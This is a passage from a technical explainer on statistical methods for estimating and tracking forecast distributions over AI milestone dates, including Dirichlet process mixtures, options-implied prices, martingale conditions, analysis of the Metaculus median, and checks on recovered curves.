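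Angelini also tested whether the upper tail could predict monthly inflation above 0.4%, which happened in 13 of 40 headline releases. An hour before the release, the economists' consensus was above 0.4% in 8 of the 13 cases, with no false alarms. The Kalshi probability was at least 50% in 10 of the 13, with one false alarm. The two extra cases are encouraging but could easily be luck.

The lowest of these probabilities are more worrying. A week before the release, the third of the distributions that put the least probability on inflation above 0.4% gave it 0.0% on average, but inflation exceeded 0.4% in 5 of 25 cases. Traders may have been overconfident, or old prices and widely spaced thresholds may have produced zeros that no trader believed. An analyst who finds a zero in a recovered distribution over AI dates should check for the same causes before reporting that traders have ruled those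 years out.

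## How do Dirichlet process mixtures follow a distribution over time?

The methods in the last section estimate each day's distribution separately, so a day with two or three quotes gets a poor estimate even if dozens of people gave forecasts the day before. Dirichlet process mixtures can estimate all the days together, so that quotes from a busy day improve the estimate for a quiet one. The best-documented example is a finance study of stock-index options, but its estimates are easy to mistake for forecasts.

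### A prior over mixtures

Take a mixture of two lognormal curves for the wait after 1 January 2027. The first has a weight of 0.75, a median of 4 years and a log standard deviation of 1. The second has a weight of 0.25, a median of 20 years and a log standard deviation of 0.6:

F(x) = 0.75 Φ(ln(x/4)) + 0.25 Φ(ln(x/20)/0.6)

This gives 18% by year 2, 44% by year 5 and 65% by year 10, all within two points of the invented forecaster's quotes. The quotes don't show that the forecaster has in mind a fast path and a slow path matching the components. As the last section showed, many other mixtures fit three quotes equally well.

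A Bayesian analyst deals with this by putting a prior on the mixtures themselves. The usual choice is the *Dirichlet process*, which the statistician Thomas Ferguson introduced in 1973. According to *Ferguson's Dirichlet Process Breakthrough* (Lijoi, Prünster and Zhang, 2026), it was the first prior to allow almost any distribution while still letting analysts calculate what the data imply.

The process has two settings. The *base distribution* says where components are likely to lie, and the *concentration parameter* α controls how many of them get a noticeable weight. The weights come from a procedure called *stick-breaking*:

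1. Start with a stick of length 1. Break off a random fraction V₁, and use its length as the first weight.
2. Break a random fraction V₂ off the remaining piece, so that the second weight is (1 − V₁)V₂.
3. Continue without end, drawing the location of each component from the base distribution.

Each fraction follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 and α, so its mean is 1/(1 + α). If α is 1, the weights average 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the first five components take up an average of 97% of the stick. If α is 4, the first weight averages 1/5, and on average about a third of the stick is left after five breaks.

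α also measures how closely the result follows the base distribution. If the base distribution gives 45% by year 5, the random distribution gives 45% on average, with a variance of 0.45 × 0.55/(α + 1). That is a standard deviation of 35 percentage points if α is 1, and 5 points if α is 99.

A Dirichlet process puts all its probability on separate points, so using one directly for an AI milestone would make arrival possible on certain exact days and impossible on the days between them. A *Dirichlet process mixture* replaces each point with a smooth curve, such as a lognormal centred there. The analyst doesn't have to choose the number of curves, because the method averages over mixtures with different numbers of them, giving more weight to those that better fit the data and the prior.

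### Components that move

The simplest ways to model quotes from several days are to pool them all into one distribution, which hides any change over time, or to fit a separate distribution to each day, which ignores the information in neighbouring days. *The Dependent Dirichlet Process and Related Models* (Quintana, Müller and colleagues, 2020) describes these as the two extremes of "borrowing strength", and most applications need something in between.

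Giving each day a separate Dirichlet process and letting the days share a base distribution, such as a normal curve with an unknown mean and width, is only a partial fix, as Quintana and colleagues show. If the data on two days form the same three clusters, the model learns the general location and spread but does not predict three clusters on a third day.

The *dependent Dirichlet process*, which Steven MacEachern developed around 1999, links the components themselves across time. Their weights, locations or both can change, while the distribution on any single day still follows a Dirichlet process. *Dependent Dirichlet processes via thinning* (2025) describes it as arguably still the most popular prior of its type.

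Rodríguez and ter Horst (2008), in *Bayesian Dynamic Density Estimation*, keep the weights fixed and let the locations move. In the simplest case, each location θ follows a random walk:

θ(today) = θ(yesterday) + a random step with variance W

In the two-component example, suppose the median of the first component moves from 4 years to 3 and everything else stays the same. The probabilities rise to 26% by year 2, 52% by year 5 and 70% by year 10. The mixture's median falls from 6.0 years to 4.6. Its 90th percentile falls only from 27 years to 25, because the slow component largely determines it.

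Rodríguez and ter Horst point out that fixed weights can still represent a group of forecasters that shrinks or grows, because components can merge. If three components with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 start at different dates, and the second later moves on top of the first, the mixture behaves as if the first had a weight of 0.7. Fixing the weights means the model needs a few more components, but the calculation stays almost as simple as for a single day.

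If W is zero, every day has the same distribution. A larger W makes the days less alike, but when the weights are fixed, no value of W makes them fully independent. As α approaches zero, only one component is left, and the model becomes a *Kalman filter*, a standard method for tracking one moving quantity from noisy measurements.

### How a quiet day borrows from its neighbours

The Kalman filter also does the borrowing within each component. Suppose one component describes forecasters whose median dates cluster around 2034. Let R be the variance of the model's estimate of the centre before it sees today's answers, V the variance of individual answers around the centre, and n the number of answers today. The updated estimate is

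new centre = old centre + [R/(R + V/n)] × (today's average − old centre)

Suppose yesterday's centre was 2034 with a variance of 1, and the daily step variance is 0.25, so R is 1.25. Individual answers have a standard deviation of 3 years, so V is 9, and today's answers average 2030. If one forecaster answered, the centre moves half a year earlier. If 20 answered, it moves almost three years earlier. If nobody answered, the centre stays at 2034 but its uncertainty grows.

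An analyst studying past data can use later days as well as earlier ones, so if Tuesday has no quotes, Monday's and Wednesday's can both inform its estimate. A live forecast published on Tuesday can use only the data available through Monday. As a result, a chart of the smoothed history will look steadier than the forecasts anyone could have made at the time.

The remaining difficulty is that nobody knows which answer belongs to which component. The usual solution is *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, which makes a long series of random guesses, each based on the one before, and visits plausible explanations more often than implausible ones. For the options study, each round goes as follows:

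1. For each component, run the Kalman filter forward through all the days, then draw a path for its location backward from the last day to the first.
2. Draw the width of the curves for each day.
3. Take each observation in turn and assign it to a component again. The chance of joining an existing component is proportional to the number of other observations in it times how well it fits. The chance of starting a new component is proportional to α times how well the base distribution fits.
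4. Draw new values for the settings, such as the typical size of a daily step.

In the third step, a component with 30 members and a fit of 0.02 scores 0.6, and one with 5 members and a fit of 0.10 scores 0.5. If α is 1 and the base distribution has a fit of 0.01, a new component scores 0.01. The observation joins the large component with 54% probability, the small one with 45%, and a new one with 1%. Observations are more likely to join large components, so the method usually ends up with only a few components.

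### The study of S&P 500 options

*Measuring Expectations in Options Markets* (Rodríguez and ter Horst, 2009) applies this kind of model to options on the S&P 500 share index. The data cover 4,385 trades over 306 days between January 1993 and March 1994, with 0 to 26 trades a day. All the options had three months to run.

Where a call option gives the right to buy at the strike price X, a put option gives the right to sell. Someone who buys a call and sells a put with the same strike will end up buying the index at X whatever happens. If the index finishes above X, they use the call, and if it finishes below X, the owner of the put sells to them. The pair should therefore cost the same as the index today minus the present value of X. This condition is called *put–call parity*:

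C − P = S − X e^(−rτ)

Here C and P are the prices of the call and the put, S is the current index level, r is the interest rate and τ is the time to expiry in years. A gap larger than the cost of trading allows arbitrage.

Rodríguez and ter Horst solve the equation for S, which turns each pair of option prices into an implied current price. Suppose a call with a strike of 450 costs 14, the matching put costs 12, and the interest rate is 3%. The present value of the strike is 446.6, so the implied price is 14 − 12 + 446.6 = 448.6. If the index is at 455, the difference is −6.4 points. These differences are the data for the mixture model.

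The implied prices averaged about 7 points (1.5%) below the index, which Rodríguez and ter Horst attribute to trading costs. Simple daily averages varied widely, especially in the summer of 1993, when a few extreme values could dominate the average on a day with little trading. The model's daily means and medians stayed between about 0 and 10 points below the index. The model also produced curves for two trading days in February 1993 with no data.

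The estimated distributions had a long tail on the low side and sometimes more than one peak. The middle half of the implied prices usually lay within a range of 5 points, but this range widened sharply in late summer 1993. On most days the model put 5% to 10% of the distribution at least 15 points below the index, and at times as much as 25%. Rodríguez and ter Horst interpret that share as the proportion of market participants who thought the index overvalued, and consider the low tail a real feature of their behaviour.

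This interpretation is doubtful. If parity held exactly, every implied price would equal the index and there would be no distribution to estimate, so the data consist entirely of departures from parity. Some departures reached 15% of the index, far more than the cost of trading, so a trader who saw one could have made a nearly certain profit whatever they thought the index was worth. More likely, the recorded call, put and index prices came from different moments, which would also explain why the spread was widest when trading was thin.

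Dividends could add to the gap, because the study's parity formula leaves out the dividends that come with owning the index but not the option pair. At an assumed dividend yield of 3% a year, three months of dividends would lower each implied price by about 0.75%, half of the average gap, unless the data already allow for this.

The mixture model can produce a plausible-looking curve whether or not parity holds. If parity fails because prices are stale or dividends are missing, the curve still describes the calculated differences, but those differences no longer measure what traders think the index is worth.

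Rodríguez and ter Horst themselves stress another limit, which is that their distribution describes the spread of implied prices for the index today, not the risk-neutral distribution of the index when the options expire. The two can be completely different. If investors expected a volatile quarter, calls and puts would both be expensive, but the differences between their prices could still imply a current price of exactly 450 at every strike. The model would then show no spread, even though investors were very uncertain about the future. If the implied price follows a *martingale*, meaning that its expected change is always zero, the current and future distributions have the same mean, but this does not determine the width of the future one.

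### Opinions about the date, or the date itself?

The same distinction applies to AI dates. If an analyst treats each forecaster's median year as a draw, the result is an opinion distribution. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports on a 2019 survey, has both kinds of information. The combined forecasts of 289 respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, and the paper plots the curves of 50 respondents chosen at random. Applying the options model to the respondents' 50% years would show how much they disagree, whether they form separate camps and, with repeated surveys, how those camps move, but it would not give the probability of arrival by 2060.

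If the model mistakenly treats years 2, 5 and 10 in the invented quotes as three draws, the calculation doesn't use the probabilities of 20%, 45% and 65%. The result would be the same if the forecaster had said 1%, 2% and 3%.

To forecast the date, an analyst has to treat each quote as a noisy reading of F_t(d). The model below is a construction that combines the parts described so far, and it is not a published method. It starts with a mixture over waiting times and a never mass π:

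F_t(d) = (1 − π) Σₗ wₗ G(d − t; mₗₜ, sₗ)

G is the lognormal probability of arrival within d − t years, and wₗ, mₗₜ and sₗ are the weight, median and log standard deviation of component l. The weights come from stick-breaking and the logarithms of the medians follow random walks. A second equation connects the curve to quote i from forecaster j:

log-odds of the quote = log-odds of F_t(dᵢ) + bⱼ + eᵢ

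Here bⱼ is forecaster j's usual lean towards high or low probabilities, and eᵢ covers rounding and carelessness. An error of 0.2 in the log-odds is about five percentage points near 50% and three points near 20%. The lean matters because a forecaster who is too optimistic about 2032 is probably too optimistic about 2037 as well, so one person's three quotes are not independent.

F_t(d) can never fall as d gets later, so the model treats out-of-order ladder prices as noise, and they need no separate correction. Answers of exactly 0% or 100% need special handling because their log-odds are infinite. The analyst could treat a stated 0% as any value below 0.5%, which is probably what a person who rounds to whole numbers means.

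The sampling algorithm also has to change, because its step that assigns each observation to one component no longer works. An implied index price can belong to a single component, but a quote of 45% by 2032 depends on all of them. The analyst could truncate the stick-breaking process at, say, ten components and fit the model with a general-purpose sampler.

A harder problem is that the medians are waiting times, so if they stay constant for a year without news, the whole forecast moves a year later. The random walk does not prevent this, and the model needs another rule for how a forecast should change when the milestone has not arrived.

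Nobody seems to have published a Dirichlet process mixture model of AI dates or of opinions about them, although an obscure one would be easy to miss.

### How much comes from the prior?

For the options data, the prior had little influence. Rodríguez and ter Horst got similar results when they moved the centre of the base distribution from −10 points to values between −30 and 10. With only three quotes, however, the estimated distribution depends mostly on the prior.

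If each observation is a draw from a plain Dirichlet process, the base distribution has a weight of α/(α + n) in the prediction that follows n observations. With α at 1, that weight is 25% after three observations and 0.02% after 4,385. With α at 10, it is 77% after three.

Quotes about F_t(d) leave even more for the prior to determine. A plain Dirichlet process on the event date can be calculated exactly if the three invented quotes are treated as error-free. The quotes then fix the probability that the event falls in each period. Within a period, the process keeps the proportions of the base distribution on average, as the relative-entropy method in the last section does, and α determines how uncertain those proportions are. The table uses two base distributions, each with a different constant hazard rate.

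| Yearly hazard rate of the base distribution | α | By year 7 | Standard deviation | By year 20 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 54% | 9 points | 87% | 14 points |
| 0.10 | 100 | 54% | 2 points | 87% | 3 points |
| 0.03 | 1 | 53% | 9 points | 74% | 12 points |
| 0.03 | 100 | 53% | 3 points | 74% | 2 points |

Every row matches the quotes exactly. The probability by year 20 differs by 13 points depending on the base distribution, and changing α alone can make the same forecast look vague or precise. An error band from such a model therefore mostly reflects the analyst's choice of α. Estimating α from the data would not help, because these three quotes contain almost no information about it.

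The prior on movement matters just as much. In the two-component example, suppose new quotes of 26%, 52% and 70% arrive, which fit a median of 3 years for the first component. Assume that this median was known to be 4 years before, that everything else is fixed, and that each quote has an independent error of 0.2 in the log-odds. With a prior under which the median typically moves by about 5% between readings, the new estimate is roughly 3.8 years, which gives a 46% chance by year 5. With typical moves of about 30%, the estimate is 3.1 years and the chance is 52%. A small W could therefore keep a published curve almost unchanged when opinion has really shifted.

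A long history of quotes would help estimate W, because the model could learn from it how much forecasts usually move. Metaculus has years of daily medians for its AI questions. But most of those medians repeat forecasts that nobody has revised, so a model that counted each day as new evidence would become much too confident.

### Moving the weights instead

A model can also keep the components in place and change their weights. In *Dynamic density estimation with diffusive Dirichlet mixtures*, Mena and Ruggiero (2016) make each stick-breaking fraction follow a *Wright–Fisher diffusion*, a random process from population genetics that stays between 0 and 1. Time is continuous in this model, so it can handle forecasts updated at irregular intervals.

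Changing the weights affects the tail differently from changing the locations, though in the two-component example, raising the first weight from 0.75 to 0.89 has the same effect on the 5-year probability as moving the first median from 4 years to 3.

| Change to the mixture | By year 2 | By year 5 | By year 10 | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 44% | 65% | 27 years |
| First median falls from 4 to 3 years | 26% | 52% | 70% | 25 years |
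| First weight rises from 0.75 to 0.89 | 22% | 52% | 74% | 20 years |

If only the 5-year quote changed, an analyst couldn't tell which of these had happened. The 2-year and 10-year quotes differ by four points each, which is little more than the rounding in most people's answers.

Moving weights seem more natural for AI dates when news makes one scenario more likely than another. They also work better when "never" is one of the components, because its probability can change only if the weights do. Moving locations make more sense when forecasters keep the same broad view but revise how long each step will take.

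Fixed locations have a cost of their own. Under Mena and Ruggiero's prior, the correlation between the probabilities of the same event at two times never falls below

(1 + θ)/(1 + 2θ)

where θ is their name for the concentration parameter. The floor is 2/3 if θ is 1, and it stays above 1/2 for any θ. The prior therefore assumes that forecasts from 2027 and 2047 are strongly related, however much happens in between. Mena and Ruggiero suggest replacing the locations one at a time at random moments, which removes the floor but lets the distribution jump.

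The model was tested on 300 daily exchange rates between the US dollar and the Mexican peso from September 2008 to December 2009. It followed sudden swings with only one observation a day. That is encouraging for sparse data, but each exchange rate is a direct draw from the distribution being estimated, whereas nobody can observe a draw of the AI arrival date until the milestone arrives.

### Linking deadlines as well as days

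The random walk and the diffusion connect days with each other. *A Bayesian Beta Markov Random Field Calibration of the Term Structure* (Casarin, Molina and colleagues, 2014) also connects contracts with different maturities, but for another purpose. It starts with risk-neutral distributions already recovered from option prices and uses past outcomes to turn them into better forecasts.

For each past distribution, they record the probability it gave to values at or below the one that occurred. If the distributions were good forecasts, these numbers would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they tend to be high, outcomes have been higher than the prices implied. The model describes their pattern with a beta density c and applies it as a correction:

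corrected density at x = c(F(x)) × original density at x

Suppose that milestones similar to those in a ladder of AI contracts had usually arrived later than prices implied, and that the fitted correction was c(u) = 2u. Each corrected cumulative probability would then be the square of the original, so the invented ladder of 20%, 45% and 65% would become 4%, 20% and 42%.

The shape of the beta density depends on the previous number at the same maturity and on the numbers at neighbouring maturities. The model can therefore use data from neighbouring maturities when one maturity has little of its own. Casarin and colleagues applied the model to options on the euro-dollar exchange rate from 2010 to 2013, with maturities of one, two and six months. They found links over time and between some of the maturities. When they kept only about 15% of the data to reduce the overlap between periods, the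 estimated links over time fell to about a third of their size and were no longer clearly different from zero. Much of the apparent link over time therefore probably came from the overlap, since two six-month forecasts made a day apart cover nearly all the same events.

Estimating this correction requires many outcomes. An exchange rate provides a new one every day, but an AI milestone arrives at most once, and all the contracts in its ladder resolve on that same event. An analyst would have to estimate the correction from other milestones and assume that traders make the same kind of mistake about all of them.

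## How should a forecast change between quotes?

The published median for an AI date can change between quotes because time passes without the milestone arriving, news comes out, or forecasters join and leave. Only the effect of non-arrival can be calculated from the old forecast alone, so it makes sense to calculate that first and then see how much of the change is left to explain.

### Time without the milestone

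Suppose the milestone has not arrived by a later day u, and nothing else has happened that bears on it. The forecaster removes the probability on dates up to u and rescales the rest to sum to 1:

F_u(d) = [F_t(d) − F_t(u)] / [1 − F_t(u)]

With a constant hazard between quotes, the invented forecaster gives a 10.6% chance of arrival during 2027. If 2027 passes without arrival, the forecast changes as follows.

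| | Judged on 1 January 2027 | Judged on 1 January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| By 1 January 2029 | 20% | 10.6% |
| By 1 January 2032 | 45% | 38.5% |
| By 1 January 2037 | 65% | 60.9% |
| Median | January 2033 | April 2034 |

After 12 months without arrival, the median is about 15 months later. A single constant hazard would move it by exactly 12 months, but this forecaster's hazard is lower after 2032, so making up the lost probability takes longer. The chance of arrival "within five years" barely changes, from 45% to 44%, because the five-year deadline also moves 12 months later.

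These figures depend on how the curve fills the gap before the first quote. The quotes allow any probability from 0% to 20% for arrival in 2027, so the new probability for 2032 could be from 45% down to 31%. After two years without arrival, it is 31% however the gap is filled, because the 20% quote fixes how much probability has expired.

### The martingale condition

The fall from 45% to 38.5% looks like growing pessimism, but the original forecast already allowed for it. On 1 January 2027 there was a 10.6% chance that the milestone would arrive within the year and the probability for 2032 would jump to 100%. The two possibilities average out to the starting figure:

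0.106 × 100% + 0.894 × 38.5% = 45%

Under the *martingale condition*, today's probability for a fixed date must equal the expected value of tomorrow's. A forecaster who expects to be more confident next month should be more confident now. According to *Martingale Score* (2025), the old belief alone should not predict the direction of the update. For example, suppose a forecaster expects the probability to be 38.5% if 2027 passes without arrival. If good and bad news are equally likely during that year, the probability could be 50% in one case and 27% in the other, because the two average 38.5%.

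*Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021) points out that if forecasts of a whole distribution evolve as they should, the probability at each threshold is also a martingale. The condition therefore applies separately to the probabilities for 2032 and 2037, but not to the median, which in the example has an 89% chance of moving later.

A question stays open only while the milestone has not arrived, so without other news, the probability that it arrives by a fixed date should fall over time. A forecaster who says 45% for 2032 and still says 45% a year later has in effect received news that raised the probability by 6.5 percentage points.

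A ladder can be free of arbitrage every day and still change from one day to the next for no reason. *The diachronic Bayesian* (2023) notes that even a ban on "diachronic Dutch books", sets of bets made at different times that guarantee a loss, puts no restriction on forecasts at different times. It therefore proposes a stronger test based on betting.

The condition also determines how much a forecast should move on average. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) uses a result by Augenblick and Rabin that the expected sum of squared changes in a probability p must equal the expected fall in p(1 − p), a measure of the remaining uncertainty. In the example, both equal 0.036 over the year. A forecaster whose probabilities move more than this on average is overreacting, and one whose probabilities move less is learning less than the fall in uncertainty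 implies.

Careless answers can distort this comparison. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tests the beliefs of AI agents. It shows that random errors in stated beliefs add twice their variance to the movement at every step, while their effect on the fall in uncertainty cancels out. An independent error of two percentage points in each weekly answer would add about 0.042 to the movement over a year, which is more than the total movement the invented forecast should have.

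For market prices, the condition holds under the risk-neutral probabilities. Xi, Moallemi and colleagues (2026), in *Volatility in Prediction Markets*, add that a contract's uncertainty has to reach zero by its deadline. If it disappears at a steady rate, the variance of the price change over a short period is

p(1 − p) × (length of the period / time left)

For the invented 5-year contract at 45 cents, this gives a typical daily move of about 1.2 cents, so a one-cent change needs no explanation. Xi and colleagues combined this term with one for trading activity and tested the combined model on hourly Kalshi prices from 2021 to 2026. It beat a standard model of financial volatility by 15% on a score for prediction intervals. Economic contracts moved fairly smoothly, while sports contracts tended to jump. A contract on an AI announcement could easily make small daily moves and then one large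 jump.

### Why drifting components break the condition

A mixture model whose components follow random walks can violate the martingale condition in two ways. The two-component example from the previous section, for instance, gives a 44.4% probability by 1 January 2032.

The first violation comes from the waiting times, which push the whole forecast later, as described in the previous section. After a year with no arrival and the same medians, the model gives 37.6%, but the correct figure is 40.7%. Including the chance of arrival, the expected value of next year's probability is 41.5%, so under the model, its own forecast should fall by about three points on average.

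The second arises even if the analyst measures every date from a fixed day. Suppose the logarithm of the first component's median is equally likely to rise or fall by 0.3. The average probability by year 2 then rises from 18.3% to 19.0%, and the average probability by year 10 falls from 64.6% to 63.8%. Each step widens the expected curve, and the widening accumulates.

If a step in the log median is normally distributed with variance W, the analyst can correct the problem exactly by reducing the component's own variance on the log scale by W at the same time. News that moves the centre then also reduces the uncertainty around it. The analyst still has to measure dates from a fixed day and condition on the event not having happened yet.

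### The Metaculus median for weakly general AI

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast date for a "weakly general" AI system moved later by 16 months. The table combines saved copies of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) with the October 2026 figures from the first section.

| Date of the copy | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
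| 18 July 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 9 May 2030 |
| 31 August 2025 | 9 January 2026 | 19 April 2027 | 5 June 2030 |
| 30 October 2025 | – | 17 October 2027 | – |
| 20 June 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 23 June 2028 | March 2032 |
| 26 July 2026 | – | 23 August 2028 | – |
| 26 October 2026 | 23 September 2026 | 3 September 2027 | – |

The median moved less than non-arrival alone should have moved it, so the shift doesn't show that forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI. With a constant hazard between the quartiles, the August 2025 curve puts about 37% of its probability on dates before 26 July 2026. Removing that probability moves the median 25 months later, to May 2029.

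The June 2026 quartiles suggest why the actual shift was smaller. Non-arrival by 20 June 2026 should have multiplied the survival probability at every later date by 1.54. The survival probability rose from 57% to 75% for 11 November 2026 and from 38.5% to 50% for 23 June 2028, a factor of about 1.3 in both cases. Old forecasts could explain this if they left roughly 15% of the June curve on dates that had already passed. Forecasters could also have expected an unusually high chance of arrival in the following five months. Old forecasts seem the likelier explanation, since by October a quarter of the published probability was on dates that had passed. This analysis is rough because it rests on three quartiles.

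Another reason for caution is that conditioning the combined curve gives a different result from conditioning each person's forecast and then combining them. The invented forecaster and the fast and slow colleagues from the section on combining forecasts average 45% by 2032. If each allows for a year without arrival, their average falls to 39%. Applying the formula to the average curve gives 34%, because this also counts non-arrival as evidence against the fast colleague and reduces that person's weight. A platform that doesn't reweight people this way should show a smaller shift than the formula gives.

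An event's failure to arrive can never move its median forecast earlier. The move from August 2028 back to September 2027 between July and October 2026 must therefore have another cause, either news or a change in the forecasts being counted. The Metaculus median for a full "general AI system" also moved earlier, from June 2033 on 30 October 2025 to February 2033 on 20 June 2026, so that move needs another cause too. Over the same period, the weakly general median moved later by eight months. General pessimism about AI would probably have moved both medians later.

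### Who is forecasting?

An aggregate can change even when nobody has changed their mind. In an example from Metaculus, three people give 80%, 60% and 20%, so the median is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, the median falls to 50%.

The platform also gives recent forecasts more weight. Users have described the weight as e^√n, where n is a forecast's position when standing forecasts are ordered from oldest to newest. If 1,700 people had standing forecasts, the newest 55 or so would carry half the total weight under that rule. A few dozen enthusiasts or sceptics who arrive after a news story could therefore move the median a long way. In June 2025 Metaculus announced changes to how it automatically withdraws predictions, so differences between forecasts before and after that date may partly reflect the new rules.

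Following the same people over time helps separate changes of opinion from changes of membership. In January 2023, the forecasting group Samotsvety updated its AGI forecasts from an earlier round, which had given 32% by late 2042 and 73% by 2100. The new probabilities were somewhat higher. Nearly the same forecasters took part both times (Samotsvety, 2023), so a change of membership is unlikely to explain the increase, though members with a particular interest in AI may have been more likely to join both rounds.

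An analyst who has each person's dated forecasts can separate all the causes. In this invented case, the three forecasters receive mildly good news during 2027, and then the fast colleague leaves.

| Probability by 1 January 2032 | Fast colleague | Invented forecaster | Slow colleague | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on 1 January 2027 | 85% | 45% | 4% | 45% |
| After a year without arrival or other news | 76% | 38.5% | 3.5% | 39% |
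| Actual answers on 1 January 2028 | 80% | 45% | 5% | 43% |
| After the fast colleague leaves | – | 45% | 5% | 25% |

Time lowers the mean by about five points, news raises it by four, and the departure lowers it by 18. Someone who saw only the published figures, 45% and 25%, would think the news had been very bad.

To repeat this for Metaculus, an analyst would need each user's full curve, the date of every revision and withdrawal, and the weights used each day. A median isn't enough, because the size of the time effect depends on how much probability each person put on the near future. The analyst couldn't tell from the figures alone whether people revised because of news or second thoughts, but asking them why would help.

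Market data usually don't include individual traders' beliefs, but a baseline can still remove the effect of passing time on the price. Nechepurenko uses a constant hazard as the baseline for contracts with deadlines. If the invented 5-year contract costs 45 cents today, a constant hazard implies a price of 38 cents after a year without news. If the price were still 45 cents then, the difference of about seven cents would reflect good news, or changes in who is trading and what they will pay to wait.

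### What to do with old forecasts

The simplest way to update an old forecast is to condition it on the event not having happened yet, before combining it with newer forecasts. For example, a year-old forecast of 45% by 2032 would enter the average as 38.5%. This removes the probability assigned to dates that have already passed, but it doesn't account for news since the forecast was made.

Metaculus also lets users confirm an old forecast with a button that submits the previous value again as a new prediction (Metaculus, *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions*). This works well for a yes-or-no question if the forecaster has reconsidered the forecast. On a date question, submitting the same curve again would make the forecast count as recent but leave probability on dates that have already passed.

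More elaborate methods try to estimate what the group believes today from answers given on different days. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) covers 2,365 forecasters and 166 yes-or-no questions about international politics over nearly two years. Questions stayed open for 106 days on average, and the typical forecaster answered a given question only once.

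Their model assumes that each question has a hidden probability with log-odds X, which changes from day to day:

X(today) = γ X(yesterday) + random shock

log-odds of an answer = b × X(today) + random error

The factor b differs between groups of self-rated expertise. A group with a b of 0.5 is underconfident, typically answering 60% when the hidden probability is 69%. As in the previous section, a Kalman filter tracks X through days with few or no answers.

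The answers alone don't determine the overall scale, since doubling every b and halving every X fits them equally well. Satopää and colleagues therefore choose the scale that gives the best scores on questions with known outcomes, then test the model on other questions.

The method in Hassoun's thesis instead estimates when the distribution of forecasts last changed. It sorts forecasts into five bins and starts by assuming a 10% chance of a change between any two consecutive forecasts. For each possible moment of change, it calculates how well separate distributions before and after would explain the bin counts. A forecast's weight is the probability that the latest change came before it. If there is a 70% chance that the latest change was in August and a 30% chance that it was in May, forecasts made since August get a weight of 1, those between May and August get 0.3, and older ones get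 zero. The method then takes the weighted median of the forecasts.

On a question about whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019, the method found a probable change in early August 2017. It gave later forecasts weights of at least 0.8 and earlier ones weights below 0.25. Hassoun tested the method on 650 Metaculus questions, with an average of 893 forecasts each.

Both works report the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over forecasts. Lower scores are better. The two tests used different questions, so only scores from the same test are comparable.

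| Test | Method | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Satopää and colleagues | Full model | 0.096 |
| | Hidden log-odds without the corrections for bias and scale | 0.100 |
| | Moving average of log-odds, corrected for bias | 0.102 |
| | Moving average of probabilities | 0.111 |
| Hassoun | Change-point weights | 0.137 |
| | Equal weights | 0.143 |
| | Newest 20% of forecasts only | 0.143 |
| | Exponentially declining weights | 0.151 |

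The full model's score is 14% lower than that of the moving average of probabilities, but a moving average of log-odds achieves more than half of this improvement. Hassoun's method improves on equal weights by about 4%. Recency weighting without change points gave no gain in this test, and the exponential version did worse than ignoring dates. That version reduced the weight of older forecasts very quickly, by about a tenth with each new forecast, so the result doesn't show that the gentler rule Metaculus users describe would also do badly.

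Both methods would need changes to work for AI dates. In the model by Satopää and colleagues, a γ above 1 pushes probabilities away from 50% as a question nears its end, so 60% tends to rise and 40% tends to fall. The probability that a milestone arrives by 2032 should drift down from either figure until the milestone arrives. An analyst could replace γ with the conditioning formula, but choosing the scale would still require outcomes from similar questions, and few questions about AI milestones have resolved.

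Hassoun's data do not identify individual forecasters, so the method cannot distinguish a shift caused by news from one caused by a wave of newcomers with different views. It can also miss the slow decline that should occur as time passes without the event, because that decline is gradual. First conditioning every old forecast on the event not having happened yet would remove this drift, leaving only the jumps to detect.

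## How can a recovered distribution be tested?

The Brier scores at the end of the last section depend on both the forecasters and the method. A bad score could mean that the forecasters were wrong about the world or that the method distorted their beliefs. Separating these explanations requires two tests. The first compares the recovered distribution with the beliefs behind the quotes, and an analyst can run it immediately. The second compares the distribution with what happens, and for some AI milestones that may mean waiting decades.

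### Does the method recover the belief?

The simplest check is to hide one quote, recover the distribution from the others, and see how well it predicts the hidden quote. The curves fitted earlier through the 2-year and 10-year quotes give predictions for the 5-year quote. The table shows these predictions and those made when the 2-year or 10-year quote is hidden instead.

| Method | 2-year quote (20%) | 5-year quote (45%) | 10-year quote (65%) |
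|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 25% | 42% | 72% |
| Lognormal | 21% | 44% | 66% |
| Constant hazard between quotes | 21% | 41% | 71% |
| Maximum entropy with a 30-year limit | 18% | 37% | 56% |

The lognormal does best overall, though an error of two or three points means little when people round to multiples of five. The middle quote is fairly easy to predict because it has a quote on each side. Predicting the last quote is harder, but closer to what readers usually want from a curve, which is a probability for some later year.

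This check can't test the curve beyond year 10, because there is no later quote to hide. If the forecaster is still available, the analyst can fit several curves first and then ask the forecaster for the probability by 2057. The Weibull through years 2 and 10 gives 95%, the lognormal gives 89%, and the Weibull with a 27% probability of "never" gives about 73%, so even a rough answer would rule out at least one of them.

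Another check is to start from a known distribution, calculate the quotes it implies, and see whether the method recovers the distribution from them. The two-component mixture from the section on Dirichlet processes gives 18%, 44% and 65%. A forecaster who held that belief and rounded to multiples of five would give the three invented quotes. The true median would then be 6.0 years and the true 90th percentile 27 years.

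The six curves in the section on fitting all put the median within about half a year of the truth, but their 90th percentiles are much less accurate. The Weibull, the gamma and the constant hazard put the 90th percentile three to five years too early, the plain lognormal puts it five years too late, and the lognormal with an 8% never mass puts it at about 60 years. The Weibull with a never mass has no 90th percentile because it assigns "never" a 27% probability, when the true figure is zero. So the lognormal's tail was unreliable even though it did well on the hidden quotes.

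The result of a simulation depends on the distribution the analyst starts from, so an analyst who simulates only lognormal beliefs will find that lognormal curves work best. Madrigal-Cianci and colleagues' tests on simulated trading have the same weakness. A fairer test would use several starting distributions, including some that assign probability to the event never happening, and add the rounding and overconfidence found in real answers.

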